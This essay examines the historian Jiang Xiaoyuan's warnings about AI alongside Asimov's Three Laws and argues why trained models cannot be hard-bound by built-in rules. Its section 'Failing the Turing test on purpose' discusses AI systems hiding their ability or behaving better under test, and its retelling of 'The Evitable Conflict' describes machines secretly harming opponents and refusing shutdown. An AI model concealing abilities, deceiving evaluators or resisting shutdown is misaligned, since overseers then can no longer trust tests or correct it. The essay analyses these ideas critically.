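# Jiang Xiaoyuan on Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and the Limits of Built-in Rules for AI

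## Jiang Xiaoyuan, the Three Laws, and where Jiang made the argument

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his science fiction. They require a robot to keep humans from harm, obey humans and protect itself, in that order of priority. They are the best-known example of a built-in rule, a constraint that designers place inside a machine, as opposed to a law or limit that people impose from outside. Jiang Xiaoyuan, a Chinese historian of science, has argued since at least 2015 that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity. If he is right about how such machines could come to behave, rules like Asimov's would not be enough to keep them safe, though this conclusion is an inference from his statements.

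Jiang headed the institute for the history of science and scientific culture at Shanghai Jiao Tong University when he made the statements discussed here. He is also a science fiction critic and often refers to films and novels when discussing AI. In 2015 he told the journalist Liu Liyuan that AI and bioengineering were the two most dangerous things humans were doing. Liu quotes the remark directly in *智能机器人会超越人类吗* (2015) ("Will intelligent robots surpass humans?"). Two years later, in a public debate in Shanghai, he accepted the label "technology pessimist" in a word and then questioned a computer scientist about driverless cars, according to *人工智能* (2017) ("Artificial intelligence"), the record of the debate in the city newspaper Wenhui Bao. He had just published a book, *今天让科学做什么* (roughly, "What should we have science do today?"), which sorts science and technology into types according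 to whether people ought to pursue them.

Jiang's view of science helps explain why he argues about machines that nobody has built. During audience questions at the same event, which Wenhui Bao (2017) printed a day after its record of the debate, a neuroscientist said that claims pass from philosophy to science once science can test them. Jiang took the opposite view. He cited Stephen Hawking's late book *The Grand Design*, in which, on Jiang's reading, people have several pictures of the outside world and none of them is final. Jiang said that people are free to speculate about the unknown, and that the results are neither right nor wrong. This generous standard lets him raise dangers early, but it also means that some of what he says about AI describes a possibility with no estimate of how likely it is.

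### The Three Laws and the Zeroth Law

Asimov's robot stories followed earlier ones in which artificial servants turn on their makers. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* and derives from a Czech word for forced labour. Asimov called the fear that such creations would revolt the "Frankenstein complex", and he gave his own robots a safeguard to prevent this.

According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, Asimov introduced the First Law alone in "Liar!" (May 1941) and stated all three formally in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding*. He credited the wording to the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, and to a conversation they had in December 1940. Campbell thought the laws were already implicit in Asimov's earlier robot stories.

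Asimov's First Law is that "a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction ..." The Second Law is that "a robot must obey orders given it by human beings except where such orders ..." The Third Law is that "a robot must protect its own existence as long as such protection does not ..." either of the first two laws.

The qualifications in the Second and Third Laws set the order of priority among the three. A robot ordered to strike a bystander refuses, because the Second Law requires obedience except where an order conflicts with the First. If the order is to walk into a furnace and nobody else is at risk, the robot obeys, because the Third Law's requirement to protect itself gives way to the Second. A robot ordered to stand still must move if a child is drowning in front of it, because the First Law forbids harm through inaction and outranks the order.

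In the stories, the manufacturer builds these laws into the robot's "positronic" brain, a fictional kind of computer, and the robot has no choice about them. Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* (2017) describes them as the robots' core ethical programming. The manufacturer can change them, however. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), some robots lack the clause about inaction, so they may not injure anyone but have no duty to prevent harm. In Cory Doctorow's "I, Row-Boat" (2006), robots and other minds freely choose to live by the Three Laws as a kind of religion. The laws are then no longer built-in rules in the sense used here, because a machine could also give them up.

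Asimov later found the three rules too narrow, since they all concern individual people. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), vast, immobile machines do slight harm to individuals for the good of humanity, which breaks a literal reading of the First Law. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), he made the principle explicit as the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three: "A robot may not harm humanity, or, by inaction ..."

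This fixes one gap but creates another. A robot can usually see whether a person is bleeding, but to judge whether an act harms humanity, it would need to forecast the consequences for everyone and weigh some people's gains against others' losses. In *从伦理到法律* ("From ethics to law"), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025) describes a scene from Asimov's 1986 novel *Foundation and Earth* in which a human asks a robot how it decides what is injurious to humanity as a whole, and the robot replies that the Zeroth Law was the answer in theory, but that in practice no decision was ever possible.

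### "Runaround", step by step

The story in which Asimov first set out the Three Laws in full is about a robot that the laws have made useless, though people often cite them as if he had offered them as a solution.

Powell and Donovan are stationed on Mercury with a robot nicknamed Speedy. They need selenium to repair the equipment that shields their station from the Sun, and Donovan sends Speedy to fetch some from the nearest pool, seventeen miles away. When the robot does not come back, the men go to look and find it circling the pool and babbling lines from Gilbert and Sullivan.

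Powell works out the cause. Gas near the pool endangers Speedy, so the Third Law pushes the robot away, while the order to fetch selenium pulls it in under the Second Law. If the laws were applied strictly in order, Speedy would walk into the gas and be destroyed, because obedience outranks self-preservation. In Asimov's robots, however, each law sets up a "potential" in the positronic brain, and its strength varies with the circumstances. A higher law normally produces the stronger potential, which is how the ranking works in practice.

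Two things have upset the laws' usual priority. Speedy is an expensive model, so the manufacturer has strengthened its Third Law. Donovan also gave his order casually, with no hint that lives depended on it, so the Second Law potential is weak.

Speedy circles the pool because the order pulls it in with the same strength at every distance, while self-preservation pushes it away more strongly as it nears the danger. Far from the pool the order is stronger, so Speedy advances, and near the pool self-preservation is stronger, so it retreats. The two are equal at one particular distance, and the points at that distance form a ring that Speedy has no reason to leave in either direction. A firmer order would have moved the ring inward, perhaps all the way to the selenium, but the strengthened Third Law moved it outward.

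The men first try to shift the balance by throwing chemicals near the robot to produce more of the dangerous gas, hoping to drive it back towards them. Speedy retreats a little and settles into a new equilibrium. The First Law finally breaks the deadlock, because its potential far outweighs those of the other two. Powell walks out into the lethal heat, too far to get back on his own, and counts on the robot to notice. Speedy notices and carries him to safety. The men then send Speedy to a different pool, and this time they make the urgency of the order clear.

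In "Runaround", the robot has all three laws and never rebels. The trouble comes from a factory setting that seemed sensible and an order that seemed clear to the man who gave it. A person who understands the mechanism well enough to exploit it solves the problem by betting his life that he is right. Chesterman remarks that Asimov's literary career might have been short if the Three Laws had really resolved every ethical dilemma of machine intelligence. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces many of the later plots to quibbles over terms, such as what counts as "human", and to clashes between modified versions of the laws.

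Engineers took an interest in the laws too. The collection *I, Robot* (1950) brought the laws to a wide readership, and the American Museum of Natural History's *Revisiting Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* credits "Runaround" with inspiring some of the leading thinkers in robotics and AI. Clarke (1993) discussed the laws' implications for information technology in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, which appeared in *IEEE Computer*, a professional magazine for computing.

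In "Runaround", however, the laws govern Speedy even while it is stuck, which is why Powell's gamble works. Jiang worries about machines that might escape the limits their designers set. A reader could accept everything in "Runaround" and still think Jiang mistaken, because a machine may be unable to escape even badly balanced rules. Perfectly balanced rules, meanwhile, would be little comfort if the machine could get around them.

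### What Jiang said, and when

Jiang gave his side of the argument on two occasions, first in Liu's feature article, which Wenhui Bao (文汇报) published on 17 April 2015 under a headline about whether AI was humanity's "Terminator". The journal *Science and Technology Review* (科技导报) reprinted it under a new title later that year, in a special issue for the 2015 World Robot Conference. Liu also interviewed Li Jie, who directed a centre for intelligent maintenance at the University of Cincinnati, and Chen Zifu, a doctoral student in the history of science at Jiang's university. The article mixes Jiang's quoted remarks with Liu's own summaries. For instance, the passage that sorts fears about AI into three levels is Liu's, not Jiang's.

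The later occasion was the Shanghai debate on 8 July 2017, the 112th session of the newspaper's public lecture series. It closed a run of lectures on "four unknown territories": space, the polar regions, the deep sea and the internet. Wei Hui, a professor of computer science at Fudan University, gave the main lecture, on AI twenty years after the chess computer Deep Blue. Jiang then joined him in a round table with Lin Longnian, a brain researcher at East China Normal University, and Yu Hai, a professor at Fudan's school of social development and public policy. More than 300 people attended. Wenhui Bao billed the exchange as two humanists, Jiang and Yu, against two natural scientists, Wei and Lin.

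The dates limit what Jiang could have had in mind. In April 2015 no program had beaten a top professional at the board game Go. By July 2017 AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol and, weeks before the debate, Ke Jie. Chatbots that could hold a long conversation on almost any subject were years away.

Jiang does not name the Three Laws on either occasion. He may have discussed them in other writing, but these two records contain no verdict from him on the First Law, the ranking of the laws or the Zeroth Law. He mentions Asimov once, in 2015. Liu reports him as saying that Asimov had written of a rigid limit on robot intelligence, because a robot in human shape has a body of limited volume and computers can shrink only so far. Jiang thought that connection to the internet had removed this size limit. The remark is about how much intelligence the hardware inside one body can hold, and has no direct bearing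 on whether a robot will obey the rules its makers built into it.

Other people in the same setting came closer to the laws than Jiang did, so it is easy to credit him with more than he said. At the 2017 round table, Wei brought up the film *I, Robot*, which takes its title from Asimov's book, to argue that researchers should stop short of giving machines consciousness. Two years later, at another lecture in the series, a student asked the legal scholar Feng Xiang directly about the First Law. The student wanted to know whether AI has the right to decide who lives if a driverless car calculates that its best option is to kill a pedestrian and save its passengers. According to Wenhui Bao's *冯象：人工智能让我们害怕什么？* (2019) ("Feng Xiang: What about AI frightens us?"), Feng replied that Asimov's laws take the human standpoint and rest on a relation of master and slave. He asked whether machines that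 had outgrown humans in many fields would still accept human discipline. Jiang might say something similar, but Feng goes on to an economic argument, about machines that learn self-interest from a capitalist society, which Jiang does not make on either occasion.

Jiang's available statements concern Asimov's robots and the control of AI in general, so any case against the Three Laws drawn from them is a reconstruction. Applying them to the laws is fairly natural. In 2015 Jiang wondered aloud whether a program might one day generate a rule that its makers had not written, and said that this would be frightening. Asimov's laws are rules that makers write. If a machine could add to its own rules, and the additions could override the existing ones, then putting "do not harm humans" first would not guarantee that the machine obeyed it. The argument needs both possibilities, but Jiang raised the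 first as an open question and said little about the second.

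## Why a built-in rule may not hold: learning, concealment and the internet

Jiang's example of a machine that might write its own rule is a board-game program on his computer. He told Wenhui Bao in 2015 that the program improved by studying strong players' games over the internet, until he was winning fewer than one game in five. He then found a line of play from the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) that was not in the online database, and with that line alone he raised his win rate to 70%. The article does not name the game, though Chinese chess would fit.

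Jiang saw that the makers could easily fix the problem by adding a rule that the program should learn from its opponent after several losses. He wanted to know whether the program could come up with that rule unaided. He said that if it ever did, this would show that AI could learn autonomously. He admitted that evidence was hard to find.

Studying more games changes which moves the program prefers, but its makers still decide what it learns from. If the program gave itself the rule "Learn from whoever keeps beating you", it would change that too, and a program that can do this might also make changes its makers would like less. However, the new rule serves the goal they gave the program, which is to win, and it breaks no prohibition, so the example is not evidence about whether a new rule could override an old one.

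### Can software go beyond its programmers?

Li Jie, the maintenance engineer in the same article, thought that software could not do what Jiang feared. Liu sets the two views side by side and does not present Li's as a reply to the board-game example. Li accepted that AI learns, but he held that it learns only within its program and improves only in the field that people assign to it. He said that the core of any AI system is software, and that software does not think for itself, so a person must have programmed it. Yu Hai made a related argument during the audience questions in 2017, which Wenhui Bao also printed. He granted that algorithms might be able to figure out most people, whose habits are largely routine, but thought that a few minds obey no algorithm and make the laws for algorithms.

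Jiang answered the general form of this objection, the claim that an imitation of human intelligence can never exceed the original. He said that no theorem proves a created thing cannot surpass its creator, and that children are often cleverer than their parents. This is a fair reply to a claim of impossibility, but it gives no estimate of how likely this is, and it concerns ability rather than obedience. A pocket calculator surpasses its designer at arithmetic without disobeying anyone. The comparison with children also suggests a point Jiang did not make, that parents can raise a child to follow a rule but cannot write the rule directly into the child's mind.

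In objecting, Li treats AI as a set of instructions that someone wrote, and so does Jiang in asking whether the program could add one. This description fits much of the field's history. At the 2017 round table in Wenhui Bao, Wei Hui recalled that computer scientists favoured logic-based AI from the 1950s and that it was still popular in the 1990s. His example was non-monotonic reasoning, a family of logics in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. The Second Law has this form, since a robot must obey an order unless it turns out that obeying would harm someone. A programmer working in that tradition could at least have tried to write Asimov's laws as instructions. But logic-based AI failed on many complex problems, Wei said, and the field turned to other methods.

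### How a trained model follows a rule

Most of today's chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) run on trained models, whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted using data. A language model begins with billions of these numbers set more or less at random. The developers' software gives it a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the real word more likely. After a vast number of repetitions the model produces fluent text, but nothing so far has taught it to refuse a dangerous request. The developers therefore train it further by scoring its answers, or having another model score them, and adjusting the numbers again to make high-scoring answers more likely. If refusing to help with a poisoning scores well, refusals become more likely.

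Asimov's manufacturer installs the First Law in its robots, but no line of code in a finished AI model states such a law. Developers write principles down and often place instructions before the user's first message, though the model's readiness to act on those instructions also comes from training. Training makes the model more likely to follow a principle without guaranteeing that it will.

Li is therefore only partly right. People write the training software, choose the data and decide what to reward, but they do not write the behaviour that results and often cannot predict it. In an interview with Wang Jianfeng and Yang Xue (2026), *在碳硅纪元重新定义“生而为人”* ("Redefining 'being born human' in the carbon-silicon era"), the computer scientist Guo Yike similarly said that once models pass a certain size, structures appear in them that nobody explicitly programmed. He also argued that machines may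 think even if they work differently from humans, since nobody denies that aeroplanes fly although they do not flap their wings. Guo is optimistic that machines will extend human abilities, so he has no stake in Jiang's conclusion. He now describes agents that use tools, plan tasks and correct themselves. For such an agent, "I keep losing to this line, so I should study it" would be an ordinary step.

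Asimov's robots, by contrast, have their laws built into their circuitry. Clarke quotes a commentator named Frude, who observed that people can break the laws of a country, but that Asimov's robots "are physically prevented from contravening them". A robot should never even think of trying. The potentials in "Runaround" vary in strength, as a trained tendency does, but the robot still cannot act against them.

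Surov (2024), in *Законы робототехники Азимова* ("Asimov's laws of robotics"), argues that the wording of the laws doesn't fit this machinery. He replaces the robot with a crane, a shovel or a pistol. "A shovel must obey the orders of a human" is absurd, because only something that could disobey can obey. Surov concludes that the laws mistakenly treat robots as free agents. But a trained model seems to be neither a free agent nor an inert tool. It can fail to follow an instruction without any free will, simply because another response was more probable in that situation.

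The machine opponent in Jiang's board-game example could go wrong without writing itself a rule. It played well where it had plenty of data and badly on a line of play missing from its data, and its good average hid the weakness until someone found that line. A learned tendency to avoid harm could have the same kind of gap. A model may refuse reliably in the situations its training covered and less reliably in one that nobody thought to include. Defects in training are also one of four ways in which alignment can fail, according to the philosopher Yan Hongxiu, who spoke at a conference reported by Fudan University. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's behaviour match what people intend. Chen Zifu, the doctoral student in Liu's article, had a similar worry in 2015. He found it frightening that nobody knows what machines will learn from human knowledge or how they will use it, and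 he thought that the values they formed from it would be beyond control.

"Beyond control" is too strong, since developers can test for gaps and train again. But however much they do this, they can only make violations less likely, not physically impossible as Asimov imagined.

Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) is about a robot that outgrows its design. In Surov's retelling, a household robot called Andrew turns out to be creative and unpredictable, and specialists explain that the pathways in its brain are too complex for anything but approximate solutions. Andrew takes up wood carving and earns money, which it first spends on its owner's needs, in keeping with the First Law. Eventually it wants to buy its freedom. Asimov thus thought that a machine could surpass its makers' expectations and still keep their rules. A positronic brain could do this because the laws are part of its structure.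 But a trained model's skills and restraint both come from adjustments to the same numbers, so developers have to check after each round of training that the restraint is still there.

### Failing the Turing test on purpose

Jiang's second worry concerns checking. He told Liu that if the dangers of science fiction did arrive, people might not notice at once, and that it could be too late by the time the signs were plain. He also expected AI to pass quickly from the "strong" stage, roughly the human level, to something far beyond it, and said everyone agreed on this. He thought control would start to fail at the strong stage and be lost altogether after it.

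He then conjectured that if AIs ever rebelled, they would surely agree among themselves never to pass the Turing test, to avoid alerting humans. The test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing, judges a machine by whether its conversation can be told from a person's. Jiang repeated the idea at the 2017 round table, directly after Wei had suggested that researchers should brake when they came close to simulating human consciousness. Jiang offered it as a supplement, but it poses a problem for Wei's proposal, because researchers would have to be able to tell when they were that close. Nobody at the table discussed this problem. Lin Longnian, the brain researcher, replied that conscious robots would be a major direction for the field and that countries would put large resources into them.

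If some systems fail a test on purpose, a seemingly reassuring failure can increase the suspicion that a system is hiding its ability. Suppose that of a hundred systems, fifty cannot pass, forty-nine can and do, and one can pass but fails on purpose. Before the test, the chance that any given system is hiding its ability is 1 in 100. Among the systems that fail, the chance is 1 in 51, nearly double, because the honest, able systems have all passed. These figures are invented, and Jiang gave no reason to think that even one such system exists. The conjecture is also hard to disprove, since anyone who holds it can read a failed test as a sign of either inability or concealment.

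The scenario also requires machines that can pass the test, recognise it, have some aim that failing would serve, and keep to a common policy without leaving traces. Jiang suggested where such an aim might come from. He saw no unbridgeable gap between intelligence and emotion, and thought a system might have feelings once it was complex enough. Yu thought that existing machines have intellect but no consciousness, and that predictions of them ending humanity assume otherwise. If Yu is right, a conspiracy is hard to imagine, but test results could mislead without one. A model could behave differently under test simply because training had rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests.

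Taken literally, the conjecture is out of date, because chatbots now hold long, humanlike conversations and their makers advertise this. Testers now worry less about whether a model is hiding its fluency than about whether it would behave as well outside a test as it does during one.

A model might suspect that it is being tested without trying to deceive the testers. To establish deception, researchers would have to find that the model behaved worse when it did not suspect a test, and that it had changed its behavior in order to mislead them. Suspicion alone would still make good test results weaker evidence, because if a model almost always considered that it might be in a test, the testers would have few examples of how it behaved when it did not.

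### The internet and Asimov's size limit

Jiang thought that connecting robots to the internet would raise the risk further, because a connected robot could use computers elsewhere and so escape the size limit that he attributed to Asimov. He also imagined the internet itself becoming an AI, a "super brain" controlling hundreds or thousands of computers. It would not need a body, since it could order a product and have it assembled.

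Jiang named no story by Asimov, so the attribution of the size limit remains unconfirmed. Asimov did not confine intelligence to human-sized bodies. The machines in "The Evitable Conflict" are vast and immobile. In "The Bicentennial Man", the manufacturer turns to giant central brains that run up to a thousand robot bodies by microwave, and a character suspects that it wants to avoid another robot like Andrew. The company hoped to gain control through the kind of arrangement in which Jiang saw a loss of control, one mind with many bodies. Size does not release a machine from the laws in either story.

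Engineers had seen the limit's weakness too. Clarke expected many robots to keep their processing power and memory in a safe place and control simpler devices remotely, and he noted that science fiction already described this. AI also need not be humanoid, so a limit on what fits inside a human-shaped body does not apply to AI in general. The philosopher Xu Yingjin complains in *阐释的偏差* ("Deviations of interpretation") that films have taught the public to picture AI as a humanoid robot.

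The internet also matters because a built-in rule governs only the robot that contains it. When an agent works through other computers, the programs on them may have no such rule, and each may do its small part correctly with no means of detecting that the combined result is harmful. Networks also spread what one machine learns. Liu's article describes RoboEarth, a project at Eindhoven in the Netherlands, in which four robots cared for patients in a mock hospital. One robot scanned a room and uploaded the map, which let another that had never seen the room find its way around. Networks could spread a bad lesson, or a correction to it, in the same way.

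At the Fudan conference, however, the philosopher Young E. Rhee argued that even a superintelligence would remain subject to its material conditions, and that goals grow out of a being's lived experience, not abstract programming. The first point is the stronger objection to Jiang. A system running on thousands of computers would still need electricity, maintenance and owners who let it in, so more computing power would not give it unlimited power. The claim about goals is weaker because a system can do damage while pursuing a goal that people gave it.

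## Harm from obedient machines, and Jiang's case for prevention

Jiang expected some harm to come from machines that do exactly what people want. When a factory owner dismisses a welder because a robot welds faster, the robot has broken none of Asimov's laws. If Jiang is right about this kind of harm, a built-in rule could work perfectly without preventing it.

### Jobs

At the 2017 round table, Jiang said that AI experts usually answer fears of mass unemployment by saying that new technology destroys old jobs but creates new ones. They also say that AI will be able to take over more than 90% of jobs, so Jiang asked whether the new jobs would be among that 90%. According to Wenhui Bao, he thought that widespread unemployment would make society irreversibly unstable and that AI might even destroy humanity. He did not explain how the instability would lead to humanity's destruction.

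The answer to his question depends on what the 90% is a percentage of. If the experts mean jobs that exist today, the figure excludes new jobs and their two statements are compatible. If they mean all the work that anyone might pay for, AI could take 90% of the new jobs too.

Jiang's objection is strongest as a point about speed. Suppose a town has 100 posts and AI takes 90 of them. Employers create 90 new posts and AI takes 81, which leaves 19 people in work. If employers keep replacing every lost post and AI keeps taking nine in ten, the number in work rises to 27, then 34, and eventually approaches 100, because people keep a few posts from each round. But it takes six rounds of new posts before just over half the town has work. No employers have promised to replace every lost post, and AI's share might not stay at 90% while people waited.

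Jiang named no expert who held both views, and Wei, the computer scientist on stage with him, was more cautious. In his lecture that day, Wei cited Stephen Hawking's forecast that machines would replace half of 750 occupations within 20 years. Wei thought people who made such forecasts seriously underestimated how complex the work of a secretary or taxi driver was, though he accepted that machines had already replaced many assembly-line workers.

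A personnel manager in the audience described one such case (Wenhui Bao, 2017). A solar-panel factory in Hangzhou had brought in robot arms and cut a workshop from more than 300 people to 80. Efficiency rose, and the remaining workers had to learn some programming. Wei called such changes the labour pains of industrial transition and pointed out that many factories in the region could not find enough workers anyway. Jiang saw potential unemployment in the case, "or the loss of people's worth". He asked whether existing institutions and morals could bear a society in which most people did not work. He thought these people might spend their unlimited time growing more discontented, though some say they would live more comfortably or turn to creative work.

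That prediction needs more support than Jiang gave it. If people were discontented because they had lost their income, a government could pay them. Payments would do less for people who felt that nobody needed them, and he did not say which kind of discontent he meant.

American figures from late 2026 show a weak labour market but nothing like the collapse he described. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November and hiring stalled, as Sellers (2026) reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4% and average growth of 71,000 jobs a month over the year. The unemployment rate slightly understates the weakness, since it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the labour force shrank by 178,000 in November. But the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that recent job growth,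 averaging 47,000 a month over three months, was enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration was close to zero.

The slowdown may also have causes other than AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links it to interest rates and inflation. Jiang's prediction has no date and covers human society as a whole, so one year's figures from one country cannot refute it.

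### Merging people with machines

An aerospace worker in the audience asked whether people and AI might evolve together instead of being opponents. Jiang replied that some people already expected humans to merge with machines and become gods. He thought someone could manipulate people's thinking once they had merged. He said that people's understanding of themselves depends on memory, and that memory implants were the first thing anyone discussed when they talked about merging. People with implanted memories might no longer know who they were. Jiang concluded that merging might be only a gentle way of eliminating humanity.

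A machine could give someone false memories without disobeying anyone. An implant that stores whatever memories its operator selects is working as designed, and the wearer may have asked for it. The First Law would help only if the machine classed a false memory as harm, which it might not do if the memory were pleasant.

"Elimination" is a strong word for the result, however, since people already misremember much of their lives and still exist. Implanting a false memory of one holiday would be a deception. Jiang's argument is about replacing most of a person's memories, which would come much closer to elimination, but he offered no evidence that anyone was near to being able to do it.

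### "The Evitable Conflict"

Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) describes in detail how machines might take charge of people because of the First Law. Jiang does not mention the story on either occasion, so the comparison with his argument is not his own.

The story takes place in 2052. Four supercomputers, known as the Machines, manage the economies of the world's four regions. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, learns that they have been making errors. The errors have damaged several people and companies connected with the Society for Humanity, a movement opposed to the Machines. Byerley suspects that its members are disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and he wants to suppress the movement. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the errors are deliberate.

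Calvin reasons that the Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity. Humanity's peace and prosperity now depend on the Machines, so humanity would suffer if their opponents got rid of them. The First Law also forbids harm through inaction, so the Machines must prevent this, and they do so by slightly harming selected opponents. They keep their purpose secret because people who knew would be angry and might resist.

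Byerley could not safely rely on ordering the Machines to stop. The Second Law, which requires obedience, gives way to the First, so a Machine that expected its own shutdown to harm humanity would have to refuse. The First Law's ban on allowing harm through inaction, which makes a robot rescue a drowning child, would also keep the Machines in power.

The Machines break the First Law as it is worded, but following it literally would make managing an economy impossible. Almost any economic decision leaves somebody worse off, and a robot that counted the loss of a job as harm could not take over the welder's work. The designers would have to let the machine weigh one person's losses against other people's gains, so the Machines end up deciding who should lose.

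The story counts against Jiang in one respect, because he expected people without work to become a danger to society, whereas the people Asimov describes have peace and enough to live on. Byerley is horrified at first that humanity will have no say in its future. Calvin answers that humanity never had much say, because economic and environmental forces had always determined its future.

In the 2015 Wenhui Bao article, the journalist Liu's own list of worries about AI includes a fear closer to Byerley's, that people will leave every decision to computers and lose both their authority and the meaning of their lives. Jiang's closest remark is about people losing their worth.

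### Raising a tiger

If an obedient machine can do harm, making machines more obedient will not solve the problem. Jiang wanted people to think about the dangers before building such a machine.

Jiang raised this with Wei using the example of driverless cars. Wei had noted on a slide that when such a car causes an accident, there may be nobody to convict, and Jiang asked him what he thought he could do about it. Wei said that researchers still understood these dangers poorly and would go on developing the technology. Jiang asked whether he saw a problem with that, and Wei agreed that he did and gave an example.

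A driverless car's camera can confuse a traffic light with other red and green objects. Engineers could instead give each junction an internet address, so that the car could look up the state of the light. In theory this works perfectly, Wei said, but anyone who hacked the site could change the signal and cause a crash. A designer would try it anyway because it was new. (The car in this example would also be obedient. It would see a green signal and drive into the crossing traffic.)

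Jiang brought up a Chinese saying about raising a tiger and suffering for it later. People take the risk, he said, because the tiger is still small and far from eating anyone. He thought it more reasonable to consider the dangers before deciding whether to raise it. Wei replied that as long as the risk was small or still controllable, researchers thought more about whether something was challenging or feasible.

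The comparison is a good argument for acting early, since a cub is easier to give away than a grown tiger. But people don't disagree about what a tiger cub will become, as they do about AI. Anyone who decides early has little evidence and may reject some AI that would have been harmless. Jiang does not discuss the consequences of that mistake.

### "If we do not do it, others will"

When Yu said that human extinction would violate the highest principle, existence, the brain researcher Lin Longnian answered that extinction might not happen. He gave humans and machines each a 50% chance of wiping out the other, but offered no basis for these figures. Jiang asked why, in that case, anyone should develop such machines. He said people used to think science and technology were wholly good, but now had to consider the dangers as well, and so should stop some technologies at the source.

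Lin replied that if China did not develop AI, American and British scientists would still press ahead. He said a country that stopped would be like China a century earlier, backward and under attack, or might be wiped out. He added that users, not scientists, cause the harm technology does, and that fear of science would not help a nation survive. When a journalist later asked why he expected the good to outweigh the bad, Lin said that people had invented weapons of mass destruction and were still here. This is weak evidence, because people can only look back on disasters they survived.

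His point about other countries is much stronger, and Jiang conceded it: "If we do not do it, others will." Jiang compared AI with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to act because Nazi Germany was working on a bomb, but late in life signed a declaration against nuclear weapons. According to Jiang, Einstein came to see that the work was evil in itself and that he had done it only because he had to.

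Jiang's new book divides research into four types, and he then placed AI in the type that is controversial but that people now have no choice about pursuing. Another type is controversial and unnecessary. He said that Americans were keenest on military AI, much as they had once been on the atomic bomb. He added that if China developed it too, it should do so in the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite", the state programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite.

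This is hard to reconcile with the tiger analogy. Jiang could say that he wanted to stop only some technologies at the source, perhaps those of the unnecessary type. But he used the tiger to describe AI itself, and there is little point in asking whether to raise a tiger if one has no choice. The example of Einstein suggests building the technology now and restraining it later. But the weapons already existed when Einstein signed the declaration, and Jiang criticised this same delay in people who say the tiger is still small.

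Lin's argument leaves open the possibility that countries could stop together, which neither man explored. Suppose that two countries would both prefer a world without dangerous AI, but each is safer having it, whatever the other does. If they decide separately, both will build it, but they have a reason to stop together if each can check that the other has stopped. Checking also matters because a country can be wrong about its rival. Germany, whose research prompted Einstein's letter, never built a bomb.

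Jiang did propose one restraint that a single country could adopt. He advised local governments in China not to encourage industrial robots whose only benefit was lower costs, though robots that improved production technology might be worth considering. The Hangzhou factory shows how hard this test would be to apply, since its robot arms replaced workers and also monitored the product. Factories compete too, so one that kept its workers could lose business to one that replaced them.

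### Weapons and the First Law

Jiang reluctantly accepted military AI, and with it machines that cannot follow the First Law. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, points out that nobody arms a drone with a missile to keep humans from harm. The other two laws do not suit an army either. Its robots must not obey every human, since that would include the enemy, and commanders often use them because they are expendable. This exception was significant because, according to Singer, much of the money for robotics research came from the military.

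A designer might try to save the First Law by narrowing it to forbid harm only to people on the robot's own side. Singer recalls an Asimov story in which robots recognise only members of one group as human, and so commit genocide while following the laws.

A weapon could still have built-in rules, such as a rule to fire only on an authorised order. This rule would protect people from a weapon acting by itself, but not from whoever had the authority to give the order. Singer concludes that people should pay more attention to the ethics of those who build and use robots, and he asks what code a young roboticist can use to decide which machines not to build. Jiang's classification of research is one attempt at an answer, though he concluded that military AI should go ahead.

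### Wei's limit on machine consciousness

Wei suggested a course between stopping AI and leaving it alone. Yu had mentioned the ethical limits on cloning, and Wei thought legislators might treat AI the same way. Researchers could go on simulating calculation, reasoning and memory, but they might have to stop once they reached human consciousness.

Such a law would be hard to write. An inspector can recognise cloning, but Wei himself called consciousness one of science's four great unsolved problems and said it was difficult to explain how anything physical produces it. The law would also miss most of the harms in Jiang's case for prevention, because the robot arms in Hangzhou were not conscious and a memory implant or an armed drone would not need to be.

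Legislators can instead restrict AI based on its ability. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason magazine. Lin's objection applies to any national law of this kind, since developers in other countries could continue their work.

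## Science fiction as evidence about AI

Wei used two science fiction films to defend his limit on machine consciousness. Jiang had used films to explain his own fears two years earlier. As a critic, Jiang also had a view of science fiction's purpose.

### What Jiang thinks science fiction is for

In 2015 Jiang and his colleague Mu Yunqiu had just finished translating a selection of science fiction from the journal *Nature*. About ten of the stories concern AI, and Wenhui Bao described most of their endings as absurd, with an undertone of worry. Jiang said that science fiction writers and leading researchers in the West seemed to have an unwritten agreement that science fiction would question research and imagine the bad futures that might follow from it.

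The journalist Liu Liyuan took the stories as a sign that worries about AI were not groundless, but Jiang's account of the genre weakens them as evidence of danger. If writers have taken on the task of imagining bad outcomes, they will write gloomy stories about AI whether or not it is dangerous. Suppose that nine in ten AI stories would end badly whether AI was heading for disaster or harmless. A reader who found nine gloomy stories in a selection of ten would then learn nothing about which was true. Jiang's account is still a good reason to read the genre for ideas.

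Jiang's own research shows that *Nature*'s name adds less authority than it might seem to. In an interview with the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), he said that the journal was quite unlike what Chinese academics imagined, and that its fiction was the most extreme example. Its "Futures" column has published original stories of 850 to 950 words since 1999. Jiang also pointed to H. G. Wells, who published 26 signed pieces in *Nature*. The Royal Society still would not elect Wells, because it took only people who did scientific research or made original contributions to knowledge.

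The journal's editors claimed in an editorial that Jiang quotes that science fiction writers may understand better than scientists how technical change will affect people's lives. This is plausible for unemployment or loneliness, which a writer can imagine from knowing people, but less so for how a machine will behave. Some of the stories are not warnings. *Futures from Nature*, Publishers Weekly's review of an English anthology from the column, mentions a story by Gregory Benford about the human need for love.

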